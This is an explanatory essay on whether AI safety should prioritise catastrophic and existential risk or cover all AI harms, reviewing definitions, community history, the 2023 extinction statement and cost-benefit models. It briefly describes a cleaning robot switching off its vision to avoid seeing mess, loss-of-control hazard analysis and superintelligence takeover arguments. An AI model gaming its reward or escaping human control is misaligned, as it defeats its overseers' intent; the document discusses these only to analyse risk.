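# Should AI Safety Centre on Catastrophic and Existential Risk, or Include Harms from Narrow Systems?

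## What the dispute is about

AI safety is a field of research and policy concerned with harm from artificial intelligence. People in the field study how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, test systems for dangerous abilities, and propose rules for companies and governments. They disagree about which harms the field should cover. On the catastrophe-centred view, it exists to prevent catastrophes and threats to humanity's survival, or should at least always put preventing them first. On the inclusive view, it covers all harm from AI systems, including harm from a hiring tool that wrongly rejects applicants, and sets its priorities case by case.

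The two sides disagree about both values and facts, and a fair amount of the dispute arises because they use the same words differently.

### The terms

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths or billions of dollars in damage, though sources set different thresholds. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) refers to "devastating consequences for vast numbers of people", and one of its main examples is an engineered pandemic. An existential risk is a risk of something humanity could never recover from, such as extinction or, the paper adds, a permanent dystopia. The Black Death, which killed 200 million people by the paper's estimate, was catastrophic by any threshold but not existential, because humanity recovered.

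The other set of terms describes systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for governments, defines narrow AI as a system for one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. A general-purpose model can do many different kinds of task. The report's examples include GPT-5, a large language model.

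Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is harder to define, and no system is agreed to be an example of it. Bengio and colleagues use the term for a hypothetical system that equals or beats humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures these with the test batteries that psychologists use on people, and counts a score of 100% as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that the systems tested in 2025 fell short of that standard because their abilities were uneven and their long-term memory was especially weak. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the standard itself, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way.

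The border between narrow and general systems is also blurry. Bengio and colleagues class AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose, although predicting the structures of biological molecules sounds like a single task. Their reason is that scientists can adapt such models to other tasks, such as finding where a small molecule binds to a protein. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) avoids the choice by counting models at the frontier of "general-purpose or specialized domains". Anyone who wants to use biology models as evidence about narrow systems first has to say whether those models count as narrow.

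The phrase "trained on big data" does not distinguish general-purpose AI from narrow systems. Most modern AI systems learn patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, and a system can learn from an enormous number of examples and still do only one thing. A recommender, for instance, may learn from the clicks of millions of users but can only recommend. Bengio and colleagues trace the breadth of general-purpose AI to datasets that are diverse as well as large. Language models learn from text about nearly everything, and this diversity separates them from recommenders. In the 2010s, people who worried about "big data" mostly had narrow systems in mind. The announcement of the *FAT* Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency*, held in 2018, describes systems "fueled by big data" that filter, sort, score and recommend.

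### Severity, generality and time

How bad a harm is and how general the system behind it is are separate questions. Crossing them gives four cases.

| | Narrow system | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophic harm** | Someone turns a drug-design model to inventing chemical weapons and uses the results in a mass attack | A language model guides a novice through making a pathogen that starts a pandemic |
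| **Smaller harm** | A hiring model discriminates against qualified applicants | A language model invents a fact, and a user acts on it |

The examples in the top row are possibilities, though the drug-design case has a documented beginning. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that in 2022 researchers took a model that penalised toxicity and made it reward toxicity instead. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the nerve agent VX. Turning a list of candidates into a weapon would still take much more work, and carrying out a mass attack would take more again.

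The table shows that two people can both want AI safety to include narrow systems and agree on little else. One thinks a drug-design model might help somebody kill thousands of people. Her position is consistent with the catastrophe-centred view, and she should lose interest in narrow systems if it turns out that they cannot do damage on that scale. The other thinks a discriminatory hiring model deserves attention even though it will never kill anyone. Findings about chemical weapons will not change his mind, because he thinks smaller harms matter too. Someone who excludes narrow systems because "safety is about catastrophes" is assuming, without saying so, that only general systems cause catastrophes.

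For years people also described the disagreement as one between "near-term" and "long-term" issues. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that these labels combined four different things: how advanced the AI systems are, how far off their effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. These don't always go together. An algorithm in use today might entrench an inequality that lasts for generations, while a far more advanced system might do only brief harm.

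The confusion has sidetracked real arguments. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe how the AI researcher Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon, which is evidence about timing, not severity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out in reply that Bostrom's argument did not depend on such AI coming soon.

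The labels are also outdated. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) proposes dropping them because estimates of the time until AI might rival humanity for control had fallen from decades to, often, less than ten years. Calling something "long-term" can mislead when many leading experts think it may happen within the decade.

### Two communities

The catastrophe-centred tradition began with people who thought about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Its best-known text is Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Häggström summarises the core argument as follows. Machines that vastly exceed humans in the abilities relevant to taking control of the world are possible, and may be built fairly soon. Unless their makers take great care, such machines may have goals at odds with human welfare. Continuing to build more capable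 systems without solving that problem therefore risks a conflict that humanity could lose. Most of the early work took place outside mainstream machine learning, at places like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

In 2016 a group from Google Brain, OpenAI and two universities brought the subject into the mainstream with a different focus. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Their running example was an office-cleaning robot, which may knock over a vase in its way if it is rewarded for moving a box quickly, or switch off its own vision if it is rewarded for seeing no mess. They listed five research problems of this kind and set superintelligence aside, since extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily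 speculative discussions".

Amodei and colleagues also set aside privacy, fairness and security, saying that they strongly supported work on these but treating them as another class of problem. The best-known early agenda for AI safety therefore defined its scope by the cause of a harm, and included harms as small as a broken vase. The boundary with fairness was unclear, because a hiring model that picks up a prejudice from its training data, against its designers' wishes, looks very much like an accident as they had defined it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) took three of the problems from the original list, matched each with a real-world case, and concentrated on the aspects that such frameworks handle poorly.

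By then, research on fairness had been growing separately for some time. In December 2014 a one-day workshop called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning met in Montreal, at the conference now known as NeurIPS. The blogger mathbabe, who attended, was delighted that it was happening at all (*Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models*, 2014). The programme, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, lists employment, healthcare, education and policing as areas where machine learning was causing anxiety. After four years of workshops the organisers started a full conference in New York, now called ACM FAccT, and its press release said more than 450 people would attend (ACM FAccT, 2018). These researchers studied systems that were already making decisions about people, and most of those systems were narrow.

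The two groups did not get on. Prunkl and Whittlestone report that by 2020 some on the "near-term" side were calling the other side's worries an overblown distraction, while some on the "long-term" side held that their own problems were far more important than any others. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety, had assumed that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. He then learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström quotes this remark and thinks it only somewhat exaggerated.

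### The extinction statement of 2023

The dispute reached the general public after 28 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter overlooked harms already happening: the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted rules that force companies to disclose how they build their systems and hold them responsible for what the systems produce.

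On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety released its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside "societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". More than 350 people had signed it at its release, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leader of Meta had signed. Dario Amodei and John Schulman, who had helped steer *Concrete Problems* away from extreme scenarios seven years earlier, both signed.

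Objections came the same day. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut their data centres at once. If they believed the danger depended on a scientific advance that nobody could foresee, the harms AI was already causing should come first. The argument works well against anyone who thinks extinction is both distant and the top priority *because it is urgent*. It has less force against someone who thinks the danger may be several years off and will take as long to prepare for, a position that has become more common with the shorter forecasts Häggström describes.

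Other critics doubted the motives behind the statement. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*. Soon afterwards, Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that doomsday talk encourages nations to race each other and lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists run the conversation. Price and Connelly (2023) replied to the editorial in *Nature and the Machines*, defending discussion of existential risk against critics who wanted it pushed aside.

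### The two views at their strongest

The catastrophe-centred view rests on the fact that some losses, such as extinction, are permanent, whereas a society can fix a faulty algorithm and compensate the people it wronged. If there is a serious chance that AI leads to extinction, somebody has to make preventing it their first concern, and a field that treats it as one of dozens of problems may never address it. People who hold this view can still care about other harms. Hinton, whom Häggström quotes, considers the replacement of humans by smarter machines a greater threat than bias and discrimination, but says in the same sentence that those need urgent attention.

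On the inclusive view, AI safety exists to reduce harm from AI, so each piece of work should be judged by how much harm it is likely to prevent. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for this view in *What Is AI Safety?* and regard a border between catastrophic and other harms as arbitrary. The view does not imply that all harms are equally bad. Someone who holds it can put most of her effort into preventing pandemics, provided she decides this by comparing the options and not by excluding the others from the field beforehand.

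Many people hold a view between these two. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and organised the extinction statement, said at the time that attending only to present harms would be as reckless as ignoring them. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) suggests that solving AI's current problems could help to prevent extinction. If this is right, the choice between the two views matters less than the tone of the debate suggests, at least for work that reduces both kinds of harm.

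### Why the border matters

The definition of "AI safety" has practical consequences. A funder with a grant programme for AI safety has to decide whether a study of biased medical software qualifies. Conference reviewers make the same decision about submissions, and university departments make it when filling posts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's borders shape what its researchers read, whom they work with and which standards they apply to one another's work. Borders also determine who counts as an expert, and so whom governments consult. These effects grow once journals, funders and departments are organised around a particular border.

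The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of general-purpose AI, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a United Nations panel. The new edition still discusses scams, lost jobs and lonely users of companion apps, so its scope depends on how new a risk is and how general the system is, rather than on how severe the harm is. An official who relies on the report as a guide to AI safety will read a good deal about chatbots but very little about the narrow scoring system that her department may be using to decide who gets a benefit.

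## Three ways to define the field of AI safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three rules for deciding whether a piece of research belongs to AI safety. They favour the Safety Conception, which includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI systems. This definition matches the inclusive view because it applies regardless of the size of the harm or the generality of the system.

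The Catastrophic Conception limits the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic harm from future AI systems. It is a form of the catastrophe-centred view, restricted to future systems. The Engineering Conception treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, whose practitioners identify the hazards in an engineered system, estimate how likely each one is and recommend ways to lower the risk. On this view, a project counts as AI safety to the extent that it applies those methods to AI.

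### Professed and applied concepts

Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect that many AI safety researchers would agree with the Safety Conception if asked, but they doubt that the field follows it. They use the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a group's manifest concept, which its members believe they are using, and its operative concept, which determines how they actually use the word. For example, a manager may believe that she promotes people on merit but in practice promote whoever stays late.

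Their evidence comes mostly from how researchers and organisations describe the field. Wikipedia's article on AI safety defined it as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then added that the field was particularly concerned with existential risk. A 2021 paper by Hendrycks and others defined safety research as making the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". These descriptions show what people say the field emphasises, but the concept they apply would have to be found in which papers reviewers accept and which projects funders pay for. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) reports that only a very small fraction of 383 published safety papers dealt explicitly with extinction, so the applied concept probably varies a good deal across the field.

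Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose two tests for what people ought to mean by "AI safety", since current usage doesn't settle that question. A good definition should explain why the field's central research belongs together, and using it should help to reduce harm from AI.

### Holding the field together

Some philosophers in AI safety ask whether intelligent agents in general would have reasons to seek power, while some engineers write software that detects inputs a model was never meant to handle. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that these very different kinds of research, both central to the field, belong together because they aim to reduce harm.

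Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against the Catastrophic Conception by pointing out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models. Researchers try to make models resist manipulated inputs, tune them with people's judgements of their answers, and work out what happens inside them. These problems have no deep connection to catastrophe, since the same technique may prevent a large harm or a small one. A definition tied to future catastrophes would therefore arbitrarily exclude much of the work that people in the field regard as central. The Engineering Conception would exclude the field's philosophers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that any definition narrower than theirs separates related work, while any broader one includes projects with nothing in common.

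Language models produce both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because their training text contained such things. A researcher who filters that text, or trains the model to refuse, may be working on both problems at once. On this view, it would be strange to count only half of her work as AI safety.

The example is a good one, but it gives the argument only limited support. Problems with a shared cause may still need different remedies. Bomb-making instructions are fairly well defined, so a developer can try to remove them, whereas people disagree about what is hateful, and the same words may be abuse in one place and a quotation in another. Most bombs are also far too small to cause a catastrophe. And because both harms come from a language model, the example doesn't show how either relates to a narrow system that scores job applicants.

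A mathematical result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell makes a stronger link. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, describe how Hadfield-Menell used it at a meeting at Stanford in November 2023. Suppose a woman cares about *n* independent features of the world, so that her true utility is *U*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), but she can only give a machine a proxy that covers some of them. Under mild assumptions, a machine that keeps maximising the proxy will eventually make the world arbitrarily bad as measured by *U*, by lowering the features the proxy omits to raise the ones it includes. This is a standard kind of argument for worrying about powerful AI.

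Suppose that each feature is what a different person cares about. If the designers of a recommender leave out one person's concerns, the same proof implies that she ends up worse off, rather than just missing the benefits. The proof therefore supports worries about both powerful optimisers and groups whose concerns are left out of systems that may be quite narrow. People at the workshop pointed out that the proof assumes independent features, and that the conclusion may be avoidable without that assumption.

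### Reducing harm

For their other test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks every project by how much harm it can be expected to prevent, and governments consult anyone who knows how to prevent harm. The second does the same but counts only catastrophic harm from future systems. The third counts all harm but supports only projects that use engineering methods. The first should do best, because the other two will pass over some projects and experts that would have reduced harm.

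Harding and Kirk-Giannini's ideal funder does well by their measure because they stipulate that it ranks projects by that measure. Real funders instead follow fashion and public pressure, and they like results that are easy to measure. Someone who holds the catastrophe-centred view could say that a fixed priority for catastrophes protects against these habits, even though an ideal funder wouldn't need it. Their argument also requires that harms outside "AI safety" get too little attention elsewhere, but fairness researchers have their own conference, and their work continues even when it isn't called safety.

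One of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's arguments about how real communities behave concerns gatekeeping. On the Catastrophic Conception, an experiment on an existing model counts as safety research only if its lessons carry over to future systems. If two teams run similar experiments, the team that claims its lessons carry over will usually be the one that already accepts the Catastrophic Conception. The field would then select people for their beliefs as well as their results.

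This criticism is fair, but it applies only if the definition includes the word "future". Someone who thinks systems already in use could contribute to a catastrophe can drop "future" from the definition, keep "catastrophic", and study those systems directly without making any claim about what comes later.

They also worry about "safety-washing", in which a company talks about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation. A broad definition can be misused in a similar way. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, warn that if people conflate safety with other good properties, a company can present an ordinary improvement in its model's abilities as progress on safety.

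### If catastrophes score highest

Ranking projects by merit might still put catastrophic risk at the centre of the field. Extinction would be so bad that even a small reduction in its probability may outweigh everything else. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept this possibility, as long as work on catastrophes earns first place rather than getting it automatically. They suspect that it wouldn't come first, though they mention this only in passing.

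Even if it did, the resulting field would differ a little from one defined by catastrophic risk. Projects would be judged individually on merit, so a weak paper on extinction could lose to a strong one on medical software. The ranking could also change with the evidence. But judging merit requires comparing a small chance of extinction with an injustice that is certainly happening, which is difficult, and the Safety Conception provides no method for doing so. Two funders could both accept it and support almost entirely different research, so much of the original dispute would remain as a disagreement over how much weight to give each kind of harm.

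Researchers could specialise in catastrophic risk because it requires its own training and methods, while agreeing that other harms matter, just as cardiologists specialise in the heart without denying that cancer matters. Harding and Kirk-Giannini partly anticipate this argument. They reply that their objections apply to any separate discipline for existential risk, including one labelled "AGI safety", as some researchers call it, because it would still separate related work.

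That reply works against separating two disciplines, but less well against having a specialism within a larger one. Cardiologists are still doctors, and they don't claim the word "medicine" for themselves. It becomes a problem when specialists in catastrophe use the name of the whole field, because a minister who asks for experts on AI safety will then hear only from them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also recommend that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, but their argument doesn't establish this, because two teams can share results and still have different jobs. Fearnley and Habli think that even an imperfect distinction between safety and neighbouring fields may help people assign responsibilities and choose suitable methods.

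### Safety as a property of whole systems

Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe the Engineering Conception as largely technical. Yet several of the people who most want AI safety to learn from engineering complain that the field is already too technical. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) criticises the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* on these grounds. He writes from the tradition of system safety, whose central idea is that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators, procedures and organisation. On this view, an AI model, like a brake pedal, is not safe or unsafe on its own.

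A model is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but reliability is neither enough for safety nor always necessary. Dobbe gives the example of a very accurate facial recognition system, which may work perfectly for someone who uses it to persecute a minority. His other example is a weather model used in aviation, which may make mistakes without endangering anyone because crews get real-time measurements and pilots train for sudden changes. He calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, since safety requirements come from a particular setting and a general-purpose model has no particular setting. He thinks simpler models would be the more logical choice for many safety-critical jobs.

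In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw lessons from disasters such as the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. Some people at NASA and its contractors had known that a rubber seal might fail in the cold, as it did, but the organisation had come to treat such warnings as normal. Kroll and colleagues see poor risk perception again in the development of a medical model that used the cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were. Its developers were worried about bias, but they missed that Black patients in the United States spend less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Kroll and colleagues call this unfairness a safety problem, even though the system is narrow.

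Kroll and colleagues do reject questions about risk from hypothetical inventions, especially when those questions draw attention away from existing systems. So Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right that an engineering definition, at least as Kroll and colleagues apply it, would exclude theoretical work on powerful agents.

But they go too far in claiming that harm from autonomous AI has no analogue in traditional safety engineering. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies an established form of hazard analysis to AI systems that escape human control. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid, map who or what controls each part of the system, look for unsafe control actions, and describe how those could arise. The study found the method useful for identifying hazards, though only in a very simple control system.

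When Shalaleh Rismani presented the same method at the Stanford workshop, the discussion turned to its limits. Valenzuela and Harding report that the method assumes people have some control over the system and already know which losses they care about. Both assumptions are doubtful for an open-ended chatbot, and the first would be false for an AI that nobody could control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* sensibly responds that if the analysis shows a planned system is uncontrollable, its designers have a reason not to build it.

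Kasirzadeh wants to treat AI safety as the latest stage of systems safety while continuing research on existential risk. She argues, partly on political grounds, that lawmakers could regulate failures they can observe, and that people who will never agree on the probability of extinction can still agree that autonomous cars should obey speed limits. Some object that present fixes won't work on a superintelligence, and she replies that safety engineering has always been incremental. Aircraft inspection, for example, became strict over decades as engineers learned from failures. But engineers could learn from crashes because people were always left to investigate them, so this approach is weakest against a failure that nobody survives.

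### How far the word can stretch

Fearnley and Habli try to measure how far the meaning of "safety" has moved. They start from the definition common in safety science, that a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words such as "bullying" and "trauma" had come to cover more and more. Vertical creep extends a word to milder cases, and Fearnley and Habli find it in the growing concern with chatbots that leave users anxious or dependent. Horizontal creep extends a word to new kinds of cases, and here they list existential risk and systemic injustice, which includes discrimination by hiring systems.

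This is awkward for anyone who defends the Catastrophic Conception as the original and serious meaning of "safety", because by this measure existential risk is as new to safety as algorithmic bias. I would not rely too heavily on the classification, since a defender might answer that an AI that killed everyone would certainly have harmed human health. Fearnley and Habli point out that existential risk also covers the loss of human agency and of the capacity to create value, which are unlike injuries. That seems right about a permanent dystopia but less convincing about extinction.

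They decline to say whether the widening is good overall. It encourages more complete risk assessments and pushes developers to state which harms they have guarded against. It has also worsened disputes within the field, and they warn that an "everything is a safety issue" approach could leave "safety" with no practical meaning. John Tasioulas, who directed an institute for AI ethics at Oxford, complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked people to imagine that the US agency for workplace safety also had to prevent discrimination and retrain laid-off workers.

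Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply to the charge that their definition is trivial by listing research it excludes, such as work on who may legitimately exercise power through AI, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on how AI could enable new forms of political representation. The definition therefore has content. It may still not guide anyone, but a field's definition may not need to, since medical researchers don't choose projects by consulting a definition of medicine. Albergotti's comparison is with an agency, which has a limited number of inspectors and needs a mandate they can carry out. Breadth does little damage to a research field but could do a great deal to a regulator that copied its definition.

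Others want "safety" to cover more. In *Science* in 2023, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued that people use unchecked digital technology to pursue power and profit at the expense of rights, justice and democracy. Making advanced AI safe, they wrote in a passage quoted by Fearnley and Habli, "means understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too". They called for a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. Lazar told the Stanford workshop that this required deep technical work as well as an understanding of incentives and power. The approach has since attracted people from both camps. Kirk-Giannini and Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute both co-wrote *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues,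 2025).

Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of What?*, accept part of this widening. They would add psychological harm to the physical harm that system safety has traditionally addressed, but leave out systemic harm, such as entrenched discrimination or the erosion of democracy. Systemic harms build up slowly and indirectly, and they depend on politics, culture and economics as well as on the machine, so a safety engineer has no workable way to estimate their risk. Psychologists, by contrast, already have tools for assessing distress, and Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 provides a legal precedent by defining harm as "physical or psychological".

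Fearnley and colleagues count even frustration and sadness as psychological harm, but they call a system unsafe only if the risk it poses is unacceptable, so an irritating chatbot isn't necessarily unsafe. They use a "bow-tie" diagram to show how an engineer might analyse a risk. An unwanted event, such as a chatbot producing abuse, goes in the middle. Its causes go on the left, along with measures that might prevent it, such as more adversarial testing. Its consequences go on the right, along with measures that might limit them, such as a cap on how much a person can use the chatbot. They propose placing systemic harms under "ethical AI", a wider category that contains safe AI.

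They object that systemic harms are large, slow and hard to test for, and that predictions about them rest on speculative assumptions. This practical argument is reasonable, but it doesn't fit neatly with a classification by type of harm. Much the same is true of many existential risks, which their definition would count as safety risks if people died.

### Three hard examples

Each of the three definitions determines which research projects count as AI safety. Suppose one team tries to reduce bias in a hiring tool, a philosopher writes a theoretical paper on whether intelligent agents would seek power, and another team studies how to prevent crashes caused by a driving system.

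| Research | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing bias in a hiring tool | Included | Excluded | Included if it uses safety-engineering methods |
| Theoretical paper on power-seeking agents | Included | Included | Excluded |
| Preventing a crash by a driving system | Included | Excluded | Included |

The intermediate positions differ most on the hiring tool. In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, grouped discriminatory hiring algorithms with self-driving car crashes as harms from accidents. Fearnley and colleagues would place discrimination itself under ethics. They observe that people wronged by a faulty system probably suffer distress, which might bring the hiring tool back within AI safety. But an applicant who never learns why she was turned down may feel no distress about the algorithm, even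 though she has still lost the job. A definition that counts her only if she finds out therefore leaves out the wrong the tool did to her.

The paper on power-seeking contains no experiment and does not concern any deployed system. The Safety Conception includes it because the philosopher aims to prevent harm, and would include it even if the danger turned out to be imaginary. It is easy to have such an aim, so the definition depends heavily on the later step of ranking projects by merit.

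*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) examines a real crash. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and its driver, Joshua Brown, died. Tesla emphasised that drivers had to stay engaged and keep their hands on the wheel. Federal investigators agreed that both drivers had made errors, but also found that the car's design let a driver stop paying attention for long periods and that the system had not been built to recognise a lorry crossing its path. Dobbe recommends preventing long periods of inattention, and either making the vision system detect such predictable obstacles or restricting it to situations where its mistakes can't create a hazard.

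The Catastrophic Conception excludes this crash research from AI safety, because a crash that kills one man is not a catastrophe in its sense. This counts heavily against the definition, since preventing fatal crashes is about as clear a case of safety work as there is in the ordinary sense of the word. Someone who holds the catastrophe-centred view can avoid the objection by counting the crash research as AI safety but giving catastrophes priority. They would then agree with Harding and Kirk-Giannini about what the field includes, and disagree only about whether to fix the ranking in advance.

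## The case for centring catastrophic and existential risk

The case for deciding in advance that catastrophic risk comes first has five premises. An AI catastrophe could kill far more people than any other harm from AI. If it wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Companies, courts and voters push back against harms they can see, but have much less reason to push back against the risk of catastrophe. Methods that make weak systems safe may fail on stronger ones, so work on present harms may not prepare anyone for a catastrophe. There may also be little time left to prepare.

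The conclusion depends on most of these premises being true at once. Enormous stakes would not justify a standing priority if other people were already handling the problem, or if it was neglected but nobody could do anything useful about it.

### How large the stakes are

The expected number of deaths from an event is the number of people it would kill multiplied by its probability. If, for illustration, AI had a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would be 80 million, which is far more than anyone attributes to driving systems or biased hiring software.

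But a funder needs to know how many deaths her money would prevent. Suppose $100 million of research would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million, from 1% to 0.9999%. With a world population of 8 billion, the research would save 8,000 lives in expectation. If a programme on present harms, such as errors in medical software, would save 10,000 lives for the same money, she should fund that programme instead. The table shows how much this comparison depends on her estimate of how far the research would lower the risk.

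| What $100 million buys | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction falls by 1 in 10 million | 800 | $125,000 |
| Chance of extinction falls by 1 in a million | 8,000 | $12,500 |
| Programme on present harms | 10,000 | $10,000 |
| Chance of extinction falls by 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | $1,250 |

Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 expected lives whether that chance starts at 1% or 20%. A high starting risk matters only because a large risk is probably easier to reduce than a small one. Scale alone therefore does not settle priorities. The size of the reduction would settle them, but nobody can measure it, because no experiment can detect a one-in-a-million change in the chance of something that has never happened.

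Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, compare the argument from stakes to Pascal's wager, which holds that eternal damnation would be so bad that people should believe in God however unlikely his existence. An infinite loss outweighs everything else at any probability above zero. They accept that a rogue AI could conceivably cause extinction, but think this so unlikely that it should not rank with pandemics and nuclear war. Similarly, a large asteroid could end civilisation, but governments spend little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is improbable.

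The comparison is a good objection to arguments that rely on an infinite loss, but not to the table, where every number is finite and the extinction research can come out worse. Few people in the field think the probability is tiny, either. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. An estimate that can double with the wording is a weak measurement, but it still puts AI in a different category from asteroids for the people who gave it. The main disagreement with Richards and colleagues is therefore about the probability.

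### Counting only people alive today

The case for centring catastrophic and existential risk doesn't depend on longtermism, the view that the long-run future matters a great deal morally, though many people associate the two. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years.

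Shulman and Thornley suppose that the package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that comes to 181,500 lives saved in expectation. The Department of Transportation values a life at $7 million or more when it assesses safety measures, which makes the benefit worth $1.27 trillion. They then discount this at 7% a year, a high rate, as if every benefit arrived at the end of the decade, and still get $646 billion, well above the cost. About four-fifths of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

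The calculation supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do, but it gives weaker support for singling out AI. AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise, and nearly all the rest is for pandemics. They defend the 0.1-point reduction in risk as a low bar for the whole package, so their figures don't show what the AI part achieves. But on their assumptions, $10 billion spent on AI would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe by only about one in 65,000.

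Passing a cost-benefit test is also far from showing that the package is the best option. Worldwide, it would save 5 million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each. An American regulator would consider that very cheap, but the hypothetical programme on present harms saved lives for $10,000 each.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much to spend on AI risk in particular. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in lost economic activity in the face of a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. If an American life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, more than a year of GDP per person. In his model, the best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies

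*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

where *δ* is the risk of extinction, *v* is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption, and *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With *δ* at 1%, *v* at 180 and *η* at a cautious 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of its income. When Jones solves the full model with his preferred assumptions, the answer rises to 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, with no weight at all on future people.

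Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different values for the unknown quantities. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was optimal in 65% of the runs, and spending nothing was optimal in 33%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't probabilities that the spending is justified. Spending nothing was optimal mostly when the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. If spending is one-fifth as effective as in his main case, the optimal amount falls from 15.8% of GDP to zero.

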